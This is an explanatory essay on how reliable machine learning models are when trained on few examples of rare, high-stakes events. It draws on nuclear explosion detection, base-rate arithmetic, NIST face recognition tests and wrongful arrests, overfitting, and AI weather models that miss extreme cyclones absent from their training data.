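# Reliability of AI models trained on scarce data for rare, high-consequence events

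## What makes rare, high-consequence events hard for a trained model?

A rare, high-consequence event seldom happens, but great damage follows if it occurs, if people miss it, or if they act on a false report of it. Examples include a nuclear explosion and a government's secret effort to build a nuclear weapon. States look for such events with seismometers, radiation detectors and satellites, which together record far more data than analysts can read. Machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns a task from examples, could help, but these events have left few examples to learn from. In 2020 and 2021, several US Department of Energy national laboratories began studying this shortage of examples as a problem in its own right.

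### From examples to alarms

A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, can be trained to detect nuclear explosions in records of ground shaking. Its developers start with a training set of signals that people have already labelled as nuclear explosions (positive examples) or as other events, such as earthquakes and quarry blasts (negative examples). The model calculates a score for each signal, usually between 0 and 1, using thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. At first the scores are arbitrary. The training procedure compares them with the labels, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the total error, and repeats this many times.

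A model with enough parameters can score perfectly on its training set by memorizing details of each example. Developers therefore hold back some labelled examples and test the finished model on those.

Somebody has to choose a threshold, and the system raises an alarm for every signal that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more explosions but also flags more earthquakes, which analysts then have to review.

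### Ten explosions in a million signals

Suppose a network records one million signals, 10 of which are nuclear explosions. The base rate, the share of all cases that are real events, is then 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that the model flags 90% of the explosions and 1% of the other signals.

| | Explosions | Harmless signals | All signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 10,000 | 10,009 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,990 | 989,991 |
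| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The detection rate (also called recall or sensitivity) is the share of real events that the model flags, here 9 out of 10. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake, here 1 in 100. An analyst who receives an alarm needs to know the precision, which is the share of alarms that are real events. Here, only 9 of the 10,009 alarms are real, which is about 0.09%, or one in 1,112.

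For a detection rate d, a false alarm rate f and a base rate b,

precision = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

When b is tiny, a better detection rate hardly improves precision. If the model caught all ten explosions, precision would rise from 0.09% to 0.10%. To make half of the alarms genuine while still catching nine explosions, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from one in a hundred to about nine in a million. Axelsson (1999) concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate also limits software that looks for break-ins on computer systems.

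The alarm is still useful, though it is far from enough reason to believe that a bomb has gone off. A signal that triggers it is about ninety times more likely to be an explosion than a signal picked at random, and the alarm cuts the number of signals to check from a million to ten thousand.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a model gets right, is a poor guide here. The model in the table is right about 99% of the time, but a model that never raises an alarm is right 99.999% of the time and misses every explosion. In *Decoding the “Black Box” of AI to Tackle National Security Concerns* (2021), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State, PNNL scientist Mark Greaves spoke of systems known to have been "correct 99 times out of 100" for reasons nobody can state, and he wanted to know those reasons. With a base rate like the one above, the accuracy figure would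 also need closer examination, because a model can be right 99% of the time even if 1,111 of every 1,112 alarms are false.

The same arithmetic applies to screening people. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) assessed lie-detector tests for staff at the Energy Department's laboratories. Its example had 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test better than any real polygraph was likely to be. If the threshold were set to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail. If it were set to protect loyal employees, only 39 of them would fail, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass. The test would then classify over 99.5% of people correctly, while passing everybody without a test would score 99.9%. The Council explained that, for a test of any given quality, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

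The committee also found that the base rate affects the number of false alarms far more than the quality of the test or the threshold does. In a group of criminal suspects of whom half are guilty, one version of the test would be correct for about 81% of the people it called deceptive. In a workforce with one serious offender in a thousand, that figure would fall to about 0.4% with the same test and threshold. The National Research Council warned readers not to take such figures literally, since they rest on a simplified model of test scores, but expected the orders of magnitude to hold. It added that nobody ever knows the true base rate in a screening programme. The same is presumably true of secret weapons programmes, so anyone calculating the precision of a real detector for them has to guess the base rate.

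### What "reliable" can mean

The discussion so far has been about how many errors a model makes. People who call a model reliable may mean that it makes few errors, or they may mean something else.

A model may be called reliable because it is well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gives match how often the events happen. Of all the signals to which it gives a 20% chance of being an explosion, about one in five should turn out to be one. Calibration matters a good deal in intelligence work. *Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop* (Borders, Glenski and colleagues, 2021) summarises a talk by Emma Hague, a chief data scientist in the Energy Department's intelligence office, who described analysts as people who avoid absolute conclusions and communicate in likelihoods. But a model can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell one signal from another.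 If 10 in a million signals were explosions, a model could achieve this by giving every signal a probability of 0.001%.

Or they may mean that performance holds steady when conditions change. This is close to the usual scientific sense of the word, which the National Research Council defines as repeatability across times, places, subjects and experimental conditions. A classifier can make few errors on signals from the region that supplied its training data and many on signals from elsewhere. Marc Wonders, who helped to organise the laboratories' workshops, warned in PNNL's *Graduate Fellow Explores Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2021) that even where developers manage to produce usable training data, an off-the-shelf algorithm might not work in a new environment.

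### Two kinds of scarcity

The usual remedy for a small data set is to collect more data. PNNL's *Sidestepping the Thin Data Problem in National Security* (2021) gives the everyday examples of checking a vaccine's safety and identifying a knock in a car's engine, where more trials or more listening will answer the question. But researchers cannot set off more nuclear explosions to enlarge a training set.

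Sometimes there is little data of any kind, as when a sensor has run for a week or a weapons programme has left only a handful of documents. More often, judging by the 2021 workshop, there is plenty of data but very few real events in it. Borders and colleagues write that many of the projects had long monitoring records from many sensors, and that the trouble came from "a severe class imbalance". Kary Myers, a statistician at Los Alamos National Laboratory, called it the "small n, large p" problem, meaning few events (n) and many measured variables (p).

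In one of the projects, Garrison Flynn of Los Alamos and colleagues tried to estimate the power level of a research reactor, the High Flux Isotope Reactor, using instruments around it that measured heat, sound, vibration, electromagnetic signals and released material. Although the sensors ran continuously and the team computed tens of features for each type of measurement, the record held only five events in which the reactor ran at a level between zero and full power. The team trained its model on four and tested it on the fifth. Splitting the record into 30-second windows produced many more data points but no more events, and windows from the same event closely resemble one another.

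The distinction matters because recording more data does not fix imbalance. Another million signals from the network above would include about ten explosions and 999,990 harmless signals. Imbalance also distorts training, which reduces the total error across all signals. Because nearly all the signals are harmless, a model can achieve a low total error by scoring every signal close to zero. Developers can give the rare class more weight, but then the false alarms return. Borders and colleagues call for methods that avoid both problems, but such methods are hard to develop. Deep learning, a standard tool that uses large many-layered networks, assumes balanced data. C4ISRNET's *You go to war with the data you have* (2021) notes that deep learning suits cases where people can gather millions of commonplace examples and the stakes are low.

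### The workshops of 2020 and 2021

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile and works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, held a series of workshops on these problems. More than 170 people joined the first, on 15 and 16 September 2020, which covered explainability, or methods for finding out why a model gives a particular answer. Alexander, Borders, Sheffield and Wonders wrote it up in *Workshop Report for Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection* (2020). One lesson Borders and colleagues took from it is that the intended use should determine the choice of method, so researchers need to work closely with the people who will rely on the system.

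The second workshop, on 23 and 24 February 2021, was about how to build expert knowledge into models and had over 250 participants. The organisers arranged it around four difficulties.

- **Complex and noisy environments.** The signals of interest are faint and lie under a changing background, and a state with something to hide may disguise them on purpose.
- **Sparse data and rare events.** Few attempts to build a nuclear weapon exist to learn from, while the records that might contain traces of one are enormous.
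- **Robust deployment and decision support.** Standard training assumes that the examples a model learns from and the cases it later meets come independently from one and the same source. Simulations and staged experiments, which developers use to fill gaps, differ from the real thing, and no one can list every route to a weapon in advance.
- **Early detection and signature discovery.** Governments want to notice a weapons programme in its first stages, which may mean recognising signs that appear in no training set.

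Scarcity is one of the four difficulties, and it makes the other three worse. For example, the common remedy for a model that fails in new settings is to train it on data from many settings. Borders and colleagues regard this as difficult or infeasible in the nuclear field, where large or representative sets of verified examples do not exist.

The speakers wanted slightly different things from a model. Angie Sheffield, who ran the NNSA's data science research, said that decisions on diplomacy or military action leave "no room for error and little tolerance for false positives". Hague said that analysts typically prioritise a high detection rate, and that a system need not be perfect to be useful. The base-rate arithmetic supports Hague's framing, because no threshold removes both kinds of error, and a detector that must almost never raise a false alarm will miss real events.

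In NNSA's workshop announcement, *Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection* (2021), Sheffield called proliferation detection nearly intractable for any technique, but also wrote that government partners were already using the new systems to detect proliferation successfully. The announcement gives no figures for that success, so it is hard to judge how far the systems had progressed by then.

### The argument from Pacific Northwest

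PNNL's *Explainable AI* (2021), written for a general audience, points out that photographs of faces are almost limitless, so a system can learn enough about eyes, noses and mouths to decide whether to unlock a phone. Data on nuclear explosions and weapons development, by contrast, are sparse, which makes training less reliable. The laboratory concludes that sparse data increase "the need to understand every step of the process".

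Greaves pointed out that Amazon's technology for deciding that a customer is ready to buy a lawnmower cannot simply be used to decide whether a nation is ready to build a nuclear weapon. Amazon has massive data, and a mistaken lawnmower recommendation does little harm. A "mistaken probability" that a country possesses a nuclear weapon is far more serious. A system that makes nuclear assessments must therefore at least explain its conclusions, so that people can check them and use their own expertise to correct for the gaps left by sparse training data.

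The comparison changes both the amount of data and the seriousness of a mistake. High stakes alone do not show that anyone needs to see inside a model. If a system had faced a hundred thousand real cases like the next one, a count of its errors might be reason enough to rely on it, however it worked inside. With only five or ten events, there is hardly a track record to count, so examining how the model reached its answer looks like the natural substitute. Read this way, the argument is a good one, but the laboratory does not spell it out, and its short feature about its own research includes no supporting measurements.

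It also contains two demands: Greaves's request for explanations good enough for an expert to catch a mistake, and the much stronger demand that every step be understood. A model could meet the weaker demand while most of its calculation stayed opaque. Either demand is useful only if people can recover a model's real reasons in a form they can check, and PNNL offers no evidence on whether they can.

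## How does face recognition gain from having so much data?

PNNL chose face recognition as its example of a task with almost unlimited data. Having so many photographs helps developers train a system and lets outsiders measure how often it makes mistakes.

### From a photograph to a match

A face recognition system first finds the face in a photograph and aligns it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations, then turns the image into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called an embedding or template. To compare two photographs, the system calculates a similarity score from their embeddings and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. The system's owner sets the threshold to suit a policy, as Grother (2026) explains in the talk *Face Recognition*. Patrick Grother works at the US National Institute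 of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests these systems.

Each embedding is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and training aims to place photographs of one person close together there. In one common method, developers show the network three photographs at a time: a starting photograph A, another photograph S of the same person, and a photograph O of somebody else. The penalty for each trio is

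max(0, d(A, S) − d(A, O) + m),

where d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin that the developers choose. The penalty is zero only if O lies farther from A than S does, by at least m. Otherwise the training procedure adjusts the network to bring A and S closer together and push O away.

After millions of these adjustments, the network produces measurements that can tell apart even faces that were not in the training photographs. A phone or a police force can then enrol a new person from a single picture. The developers still need a great many pictures of other people, taken in different light, at different angles and years apart, so that the network learns which differences between two pictures to ignore.

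Such pictures are easy to get. For *WebFace260M* (2021), a team from Tsinghua University, the company XForwardAI and Imperial College London drew up a list of 4 million names and downloaded 260 million faces from the internet. Many were duplicates or showed the wrong person, so the team trained a network on part of the data and used it to clean the rest automatically. That left 42 million photographs of 2 million people, about 21 each. The team had discarded about five of every six photographs and still had what it believed to be the largest public training set for faces. Archives of nuclear explosions are too small to lose that share of their records.

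### The learning curve

To find out what extra data is worth, developers train the same model on larger and larger samples and measure its error on examples it has not seen. The results often follow a curve of roughly this form, where n is the number of training examples:

error ≈ a · n^(−b) + c.

The term c is the floor, the error that would remain however many examples of the same kind the developers added. The rest of the error shrinks as n grows, with a setting its starting size and b setting how fast it falls. If b were 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in examples would cut the error above the floor by about half, and going from 12 examples to 12 million would divide it by about 63.

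These increases are large, but face researchers can achieve them by downloading more pictures. Researchers with data on a dozen explosions would need 108 more explosions for the first tenfold increase.

The formula summarises measurements, and it can fail outside the range they cover. With very few examples, a model may do little better than guessing, and its error may hardly fall until the training set reaches some minimum size. A curve fitted to millions of faces is therefore a poor basis for predicting the error rate of a model trained on twelve examples.

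Face recognition also improves for reasons other than more data. The WebFace260M paper reports that a tenth of its cleaned set, about 4 million photographs, gave better results than earlier public training sets. Cleaner labels and a better mix of people could each account for some of that gain.

Grother lists very poor images, long-term ageing, children and injuries as the main sources of remaining error. More data of the right kind, such as repeated photographs of growing children, might reduce some of these errors. Identical twins are harder, because an ordinary photograph may contain almost nothing to tell them apart. Some of the remaining error may also come from mistakes in the records. In NIST's searches of 12 million police mugshots, some apparent false matches arise because the database lists one person under two identities.

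### Error rates in the official tests

NIST measures two error rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that score below it. In the terms used for explosions, a false match is a false alarm and a false non-match is a missed event. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses, so a miss rate means little without the false match rate at the same threshold.

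Developers worldwide send their algorithms to NIST, which runs them on photographs the developers never see. The figures below come from *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, in which Neurotechnology, one of the competing companies, summarizes NIST's results as of 19 October 2026. On that date, NIST listed 451 algorithms, one per developer, though some lacked results for some types of photograph.

| Photographs compared | False match rate | Lowest false non-match rate | Median false non-match rate |
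|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots, 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photograph and border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photograph and unattended kiosk photograph | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The best algorithms have become far more accurate. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through old and new software. One algorithm from 2014 gave the photographs a similarity score that 48% of pairs of different people would equal or exceed. With algorithms from 2024 and 2025, fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score as high as the Lennon photographs.

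Testers can check claims like these because they can compare each photograph with every other. Photographs of 10,000 people, one each, give 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 pairs of different people, or about 50 million. At a false match rate of one in a million, a tester should see about 50 false matches, which is enough to estimate the rate. The estimate is less precise than one from 50 million independent trials, because each face appears in 9,999 pairs. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) used far more data, with 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people, and NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences ran 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people through 189 algorithms.

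Misses are harder to count, because each test needs two photographs of the same person. If 10,000 people supply two pictures each, there are only 10,000 such pairs. An algorithm with a miss rate of 0.2% would fail on about 20 of them, which is still enough for a usable estimate of the rate.

Developers of an explosion detector can't do anything similar with only a dozen explosions. They can measure the detector's false alarm rate well enough if they have plenty of labelled earthquakes and quarry blasts, at least for the regions those records cover. But they have to estimate its detection rate from the twelve explosions, and a detector that caught all of them might still miss one in ten over the long run.

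### Searching ten million faces

Unlocking a phone, the example in PNNL's feature, requires one comparison with the enrolled owner's face. Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, and at that rate a stranger who picks up the phone will almost certainly fail to unlock it.

A police force that searches a database of 10 million faces makes 10 million comparisons, so at the same false match rate it should expect about 10 wrong candidates. If the wanted person is in the database and the system finds them, the list holds about 11 names and one is right, a precision of about 9%. If the person is not in the database, every name is wrong. The base-rate problem therefore remains even in a field with abundant training data.

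A higher threshold shortens the list of candidates. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* describes an earlier NIST test on 12 million mugshots, with thresholds set so that only 0.3% of searches for people outside the database returned a match. The best algorithm missed 0.12% of the people who were in it. If a search amounts to 12 million separate comparisons, that threshold allows about one false match in 4 billion comparisons. This conversion is approximate because some algorithms search in other ways, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. In 2025 the Japanese company NEC led the same 12-million-face category with an error rate of 0.07%, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*, and IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August 2026 that it had taken first place. With good mugshots, the leading systems can search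 a population the size of a large city and seldom name the wrong person.

Police often use no threshold. They ask the software for a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight with the highest scores, and leave a human reviewer to choose. Grother points out that the software's false alarm rate is then 100% whenever the wanted person is not in the database, because it always returns somebody. The reviewer has to catch these false matches, and people are poor at comparing photographs of strangers. Grother rates algorithms as far better at it, especially when the reviewer is tired, untrained or short of time.

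### Uneven data and poor photographs

An average over millions of people can hide large differences between groups. Grother gives results for one algorithm at a threshold set for an overall false match rate of about 3 in 100,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, the algorithm falsely matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and two men born in Ghana about once in 1,550, some fifteen times as often. It falsely matched a man born in Poland with a man born in Ghana at most about once in a million comparisons. Most pairs drawn from a worldwide collection are similarly easy to tell apart, so the overall rate understates the risk to someone when the database contains many people who look like them.

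NIST says that these differences appear even in excellent pictures, and that they can arise when the training data contain too few people from a group. A set of 42 million photographs may still include few pictures of some groups whose faces the model must tell apart. Missed matches have more to do with photography. Underexposing dark-skinned people or overexposing fair-skinned people raises the miss rate, and a camera that isn't adjusted for very tall or short people will photograph them at a bad angle.

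The table shows that algorithms miss more matches when the pictures are worse. At the same false match rate, the lowest miss rate for kiosk photographs is about 17 times the lowest for mugshots, and the typical algorithm misses about one kiosk comparison in eight. Algorithms also miss more matches when more time has passed between photographs, particularly for people who were young in the first one. When NIST searched for people first photographed as young teenagers ten years earlier, a 2024 algorithm from the company Clearview AI missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men.

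A bad picture can also produce false matches, which are more dangerous in a police search. Grother shows two different people receiving a high similarity score when one of the images was only 32 by 24 pixels. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) cautioned that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Those rates should not be assumed to hold for stills from security cameras.

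In 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee over a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, after facial recognition software linked her to the suspect. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that she spent six months in jail. Lipps said she had never been to North Dakota, and her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crime. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and in March 2026 Fargo's police chief admitted errors in the investigation. Ratanpal reports that Lipps sued the city and a detective that September. How much the algorithm was to blame is unclear. A close resemblance would have been a reasonable lead, and checking her bank records before the arrest could have ruled her out.

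In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a similar lawsuit to proceed. According to the ruling, quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by March 2026. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at over a dozen. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches police ran.

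### How far the contrast with explosions holds

PNNL was right about the training data, and the advantage in testing may be even greater. When the photographs are good, abundant data lets developers make the false match rate low enough to cope with the base-rate problem in a large search, though it does not remove the problem. It also lets NIST confirm that developers have achieved that rate.

Face recognition can enrol somebody from one picture, but I would be cautious about inferring from this that a few explosions could be enough for a model of explosions.

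A face recognition network can identify someone from a single picture because it has already learned from millions of other faces how two photographs of one person can differ. Nobody has a comparable record of how nuclear explosions vary with depth, yield and the surrounding rock, and a large archive of earthquakes mostly shows how earthquakes vary. When NIST finds a group of people with a high false match rate, face recognition developers can photograph more people from that group.

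## What goes wrong when a model learns from few examples?

### Chance patterns

Suppose a developer has records of six explosions and six earthquakes and describes each event by 1,000 yes/no features. Suppose too that the features are irrelevant, such as whether the signal began in an even-numbered minute, so that each answer is as random as a coin toss. A feature separates the two groups perfectly if it is "yes" for all six explosions and "no" for all six earthquakes, or the reverse. Twelve tosses can come out in 2^12 = 4,096 ways, and two of those separate the groups, so the expected number of perfect features is

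1,000 × 2/2^12 ≈ 0.49.

Suppose a model learns to predict a yes/no outcome from twelve past events, each described by 1,000 yes/no features. If every feature is an independent coin flip unrelated to the outcome, the chance that at least one matches the outcome, or its opposite, in all twelve events is 1 − (1 − 2/2^12)^1,000, or about 39%. A model that relies on such a feature will score perfectly on the twelve training events and then be right about half the time on new ones.

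Most models can combine features, which makes a perfect fit by chance more likely. There are 499,500 possible rules of the form "it is an explosion if features A and B are both yes", one for each pair of features. Each rule has a probability of (1/4)^6 × (3/4)^6 of fitting all twelve events by chance, so the developer should expect about 22 perfect pairs. If the features are measurements and the model can weight each one, a perfect fit is practically certain, because the model has 1,000 weights to adjust and only 12 events to fit. *Reliability of Cross-Validation for SVMs* makes the same point about data made up entirely of random numbers.

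Medical researchers met this problem when they began to classify tumours by gene activity. Their data sets often cover fewer than 100 patients, with 2,000 to 25,000 measurements for each, according to *Low-precision feature selection on microarray data*. *Many accurate small-discriminatory feature subsets exist in microarray transcript data* reports pairs of genes in one liver cancer data set that misclassified only one sample in 90. It adds that where the classes are small, most such gene sets are unlikely to predict new samples well.

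Expert knowledge can help by shortening the list of candidate features. If a seismologist can narrow the 1,000 features to ten that have a physical link to explosions, the expected number that perfectly separate explosions from earthquakes by chance falls to about 0.005. Adding a few hundred earthquakes, which are easy to find, would also rule out nearly all rules this simple that fit the data only by chance. But the training set would then have far more earthquakes than explosions, which causes a different problem.

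### How the common class dominates training

Training reduces a total penalty, called the loss. A common loss adds −ln(s) for each explosion and −ln(1 − s) for each harmless signal, where s is the model's score. The penalty is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one.

In the earlier example of a million signals with ten explosions, a model that starts by scoring every signal at 0.5 has a loss of about 693,000, of which the explosions contribute 7. Lowering every score to the base rate of 0.00001 reduces the loss by 99.98%, to about 125, even though the model hasn't learned to tell explosions from earthquakes.

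Most of the remaining loss (115 of the 125) comes from the ten explosions, so learning to recognise them would still reduce it, but this is difficult in practice. Developers usually adjust a model after each small batch of examples. With batches of 1,000 signals, at least 990 of every 1,000 batches contain no explosion, and these mostly push scores down. A large network can also remove the rest of the loss by memorising the ten explosions, which does not help it recognise a new one.

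A model that has learned something useful may still appear to have failed. A well-calibrated model would give the flagged signals in the earlier table a probability of about 0.09%, so a system with a 50% threshold would never raise an alarm.

### Shortcuts and changing backgrounds

Even a large data set can contain shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no lasting link to the event. If all six explosions took place at one test site and one station recorded them, every explosion record reflects the same rock between site and station and the same electrical hum in the instrument. A model can learn to identify explosions by the hum. More records from that site and station would only strengthen the pattern, and the model would fail elsewhere. This is one likely reason seismic classifiers lose accuracy in new regions.

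Radiation detection has a similar difficulty. In slides on finding radioactive material with machine learning, Salathe names variable backgrounds as the biggest challenge. The natural radiation around a mobile detector changes as the detector passes asphalt, concrete, grass and buildings.

Tom Grimes, a physicist at PNNL, led an experiment that measured how much a changing background can hurt a model's performance. In *Adversarial Training for EM Classification Networks* (2020), Grimes, Church and colleagues tried to tell whether a vacuum pump was on or off from the voltage in a building's wiring. They recorded the voltage at a wall circuit, cut the recordings into pieces a tenth of a second long, and turned each piece into a picture of its frequencies for an image-recognition network to classify. They placed the pump on the same electrical panel as the recorder, then as far away as possible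 in the same building, and finally in a nearby building. The background kept changing because people in the laboratory were using other equipment throughout.

The team modified the usual training by adding random noise to the pictures, which destroys fragile patterns. They also attached a second branch to the network and trained it to predict which recording session a picture came from. Whenever the branch found information that identified the session, the training procedure adjusted the main network to remove it. In a plain network trained on the same-building recordings, the branch could identify the session very accurately, so the network had evidently learned a lot about the background. In the modified network, the branch did no better than chance.

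The table shows the share of pictures that the networks classified correctly. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Position of the pump | Training method | Training recordings | Test recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same electrical panel | Plain | 100% | 100% |
| Far away in the same building | Plain | 100% | 76.2% |
| Far away in the same building | Modified | 95.8% | 83.0% |
| Nearby building | Plain | 92.2% | 61.3% |
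| Nearby building | Modified | 84.9% | 64.6% |
| Nearby building | Modified, with unlabelled test recordings | 84.8% | 68.0% |

The modified networks did worse on the training recordings and better on the new ones, which would be expected if the plain networks had relied partly on the background for their training score. For the nearby building, the team trained 20 networks of each type and took a majority vote within each type. The plain networks' vote was wrong on 36.9% of the test pictures, and the best modified networks' vote was wrong on 27.2%, about a quarter fewer errors. PNNL's feature on thin data, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports a reduction of about 25% on real data.

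Most of the gain depended on the step in the last row of the table. The team added the test recordings to the training set, without labels showing whether the pump was on, so that the procedure could also remove features of the new background. Without this step, the modified networks' vote made only about 6% fewer errors than the plain networks' vote. An analyst studying a recording after the event could use this step too, but would have to retrain the model for each new background. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because all the recordings from the nearby building came from 12 pairs of sessions, each pair having one session with the pump on and one with it off.

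Combining many classifications, each barely more than 50% accurate, gives a reliable answer if their errors are independent. Grimes and colleagues expect their system to reach the correct answer quickly this way, because it could classify more than a million overlapping pictures a second. But pictures with the same misleading background probably tend to be wrong together, and then combining more of them helps much less.

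### Models that fit equally well and disagree

The 22 or so chance pairs in the first example all classify the twelve events perfectly, so the training data can't be used to choose between them. On a new event, each pair has a one-in-four chance of answering "explosion", and two pairs with no feature in common will disagree 3/8 of the time. The developer may end up with one rule rather than another just because of the random numbers from which training starts.

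The 20 networks in the last row of the table disagreed in this way, although they had the same design and learned from samples of the same recordings. On average they were right on 68.0% of the test pictures, but their majority vote was right on 72.8%, which is possible only if the networks made different mistakes.

Developers can train several models and treat disagreement between their predictions as a warning. Agreement is harder to interpret, because models that learned from the same few examples may all have picked up the same shortcut.

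### Overconfidence where examples are fewest

Training can also make a model overconfident. Once a model separates all its training events, training can reduce the loss further by moving the model's scores closer to 0 and 1. Under the formula above, the loss for an explosion is 0.105 at a score of 0.9, 0.010 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. If the model relies on a chance pattern to separate the events, it may assign 99.9% probability to its answers on new events but be right half the time.

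With enough cases, developers can check whether a model's scores match actual rates and correct them if they don't. Low scores are easy to check because a monitoring network produces thousands of them, but the high scores, which matter most, are rare. If ten signals receive a score of about 30% and three turn out to be explosions, the scores appear accurate, but three out of ten would also be unsurprising if the true rate were 10% or 60%.

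Forecasts of record heat, a rare event, can be checked thoroughly. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts for the world's land surface in 2022. In nearly 800,000 cases, the temperature exceeded the 1979–2017 record for that place, month and time of day, though many of these cases belonged to the same heatwaves. The AI model WeatherNext 2 was well calibrated, with records occurring about 0.97 times as often as it forecast. Records occurred 1.48 times as often as the European weather centre's physics-based model forecast before statistical correction. A trained model can evidently stay calibrated at the extremes, at least when it has learned from about four decades of weather from the whole planet.

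### A weather model without strong cyclones

It is usually hard to know whether a model failed because it lacked examples. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) therefore removed examples on purpose in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no case of it. The team wanted to know whether a model could learn enough physics from weak storms to forecast a strong one.

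The researchers used FourCastNet, NVIDIA's AI weather model, which predicts the weather six hours ahead and then uses its own prediction as the next starting point. The full training set was a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. From one copy, they removed every snapshot in which air pressure at sea level in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centre, so this removed roughly every snapshot with a Category 3 to 5 cyclone, a quarter of the data. From another copy, they removed a quarter at random but kept the strong cyclones, to check whether a smaller training set was itself harmful. Two more copies lacked strong cyclones only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. They trained five models on each version, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

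The models trained on strong cyclones forecast the test storms fairly well, though they underestimated the storms' strength. Removing a random quarter of the training data made little difference. The models trained without strong cyclones failed on the same storms. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's wind speed rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours, and its pressure fell below 970 hectopascals. Almost all the forecasts from the models trained on the full data reached that level. All the forecasts from the models trained without strong cyclones showed Lee weakening at first and its pressure never falling below 980 hectopascals. When these models started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they forecast that it would weaken.

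The usual scores did not reveal the problem, because the models trained without strong cyclones were as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong ones. The forecasts did not reveal it either, because all five models, started from slightly different conditions, predicted that Lee would stay moderate.

Those models had seen equally low pressures in storms outside the tropics. In a later SIAM News article, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that this did not help because those storms work differently. In the tropics, low pressure is closely linked to strong winds because the heat released by condensing water drives the storm. At higher latitudes, other processes drive storms, and the link is much looser. Training examples apparently have to resemble the target event in their physical processes, not just in how extreme one measurement is.

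Some of what the models learned in one ocean carried over to the other. Models trained without strong Pacific cyclones still forecast that the Pacific test storms would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 storms they did about as well as the full models. Models trained without strong Atlantic cyclones also did much better in the Atlantic than models trained without any strong cyclones. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that the team later reached the same conclusion about the unprecedented rain over Dubai in 2024, because such rain had fallen in other regions.

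By analogy, a model might correctly classify a first nuclear test at a new site if it had learned from similar explosions elsewhere, but it might fail on a type of explosion with no precedent. The analogy is loose because forecasting a storm differs from classifying a signal. Sun and colleagues also tested only one AI model and one kind of extreme event, though they expect other weather models to have the same weakness.

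In the closest follow-up, *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) at Duke University built StormGen, which takes the first hours of a Texas rainstorm and generates ways it might continue. They withheld the 96 most extreme stretches of storm from training, including Hurricane Harvey. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall. This shows that a model can produce storms beyond its training range. But the researchers had set StormGen to generate an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to infer from the weather that one is coming. StormGen also overestimated Harvey's rain over two Houston watersheds, with a middle estimate of 268 mm in 24 hours, against 168 mm in the reference data.

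In other work from 2026, Wessel and colleagues tested newer models without removing anything from their training data. They found that 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every physics-based forecast, while 9–17% were hotter than every WeatherNext 2 forecast, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. But a temperature that is a record in one place may appear in the training data from another. For example, a temperature that London has never had is ordinary in Seville. WeatherNext 2's success may therefore be the same kind of transfer that Sun and colleagues saw between oceans. Wessel and colleagues do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

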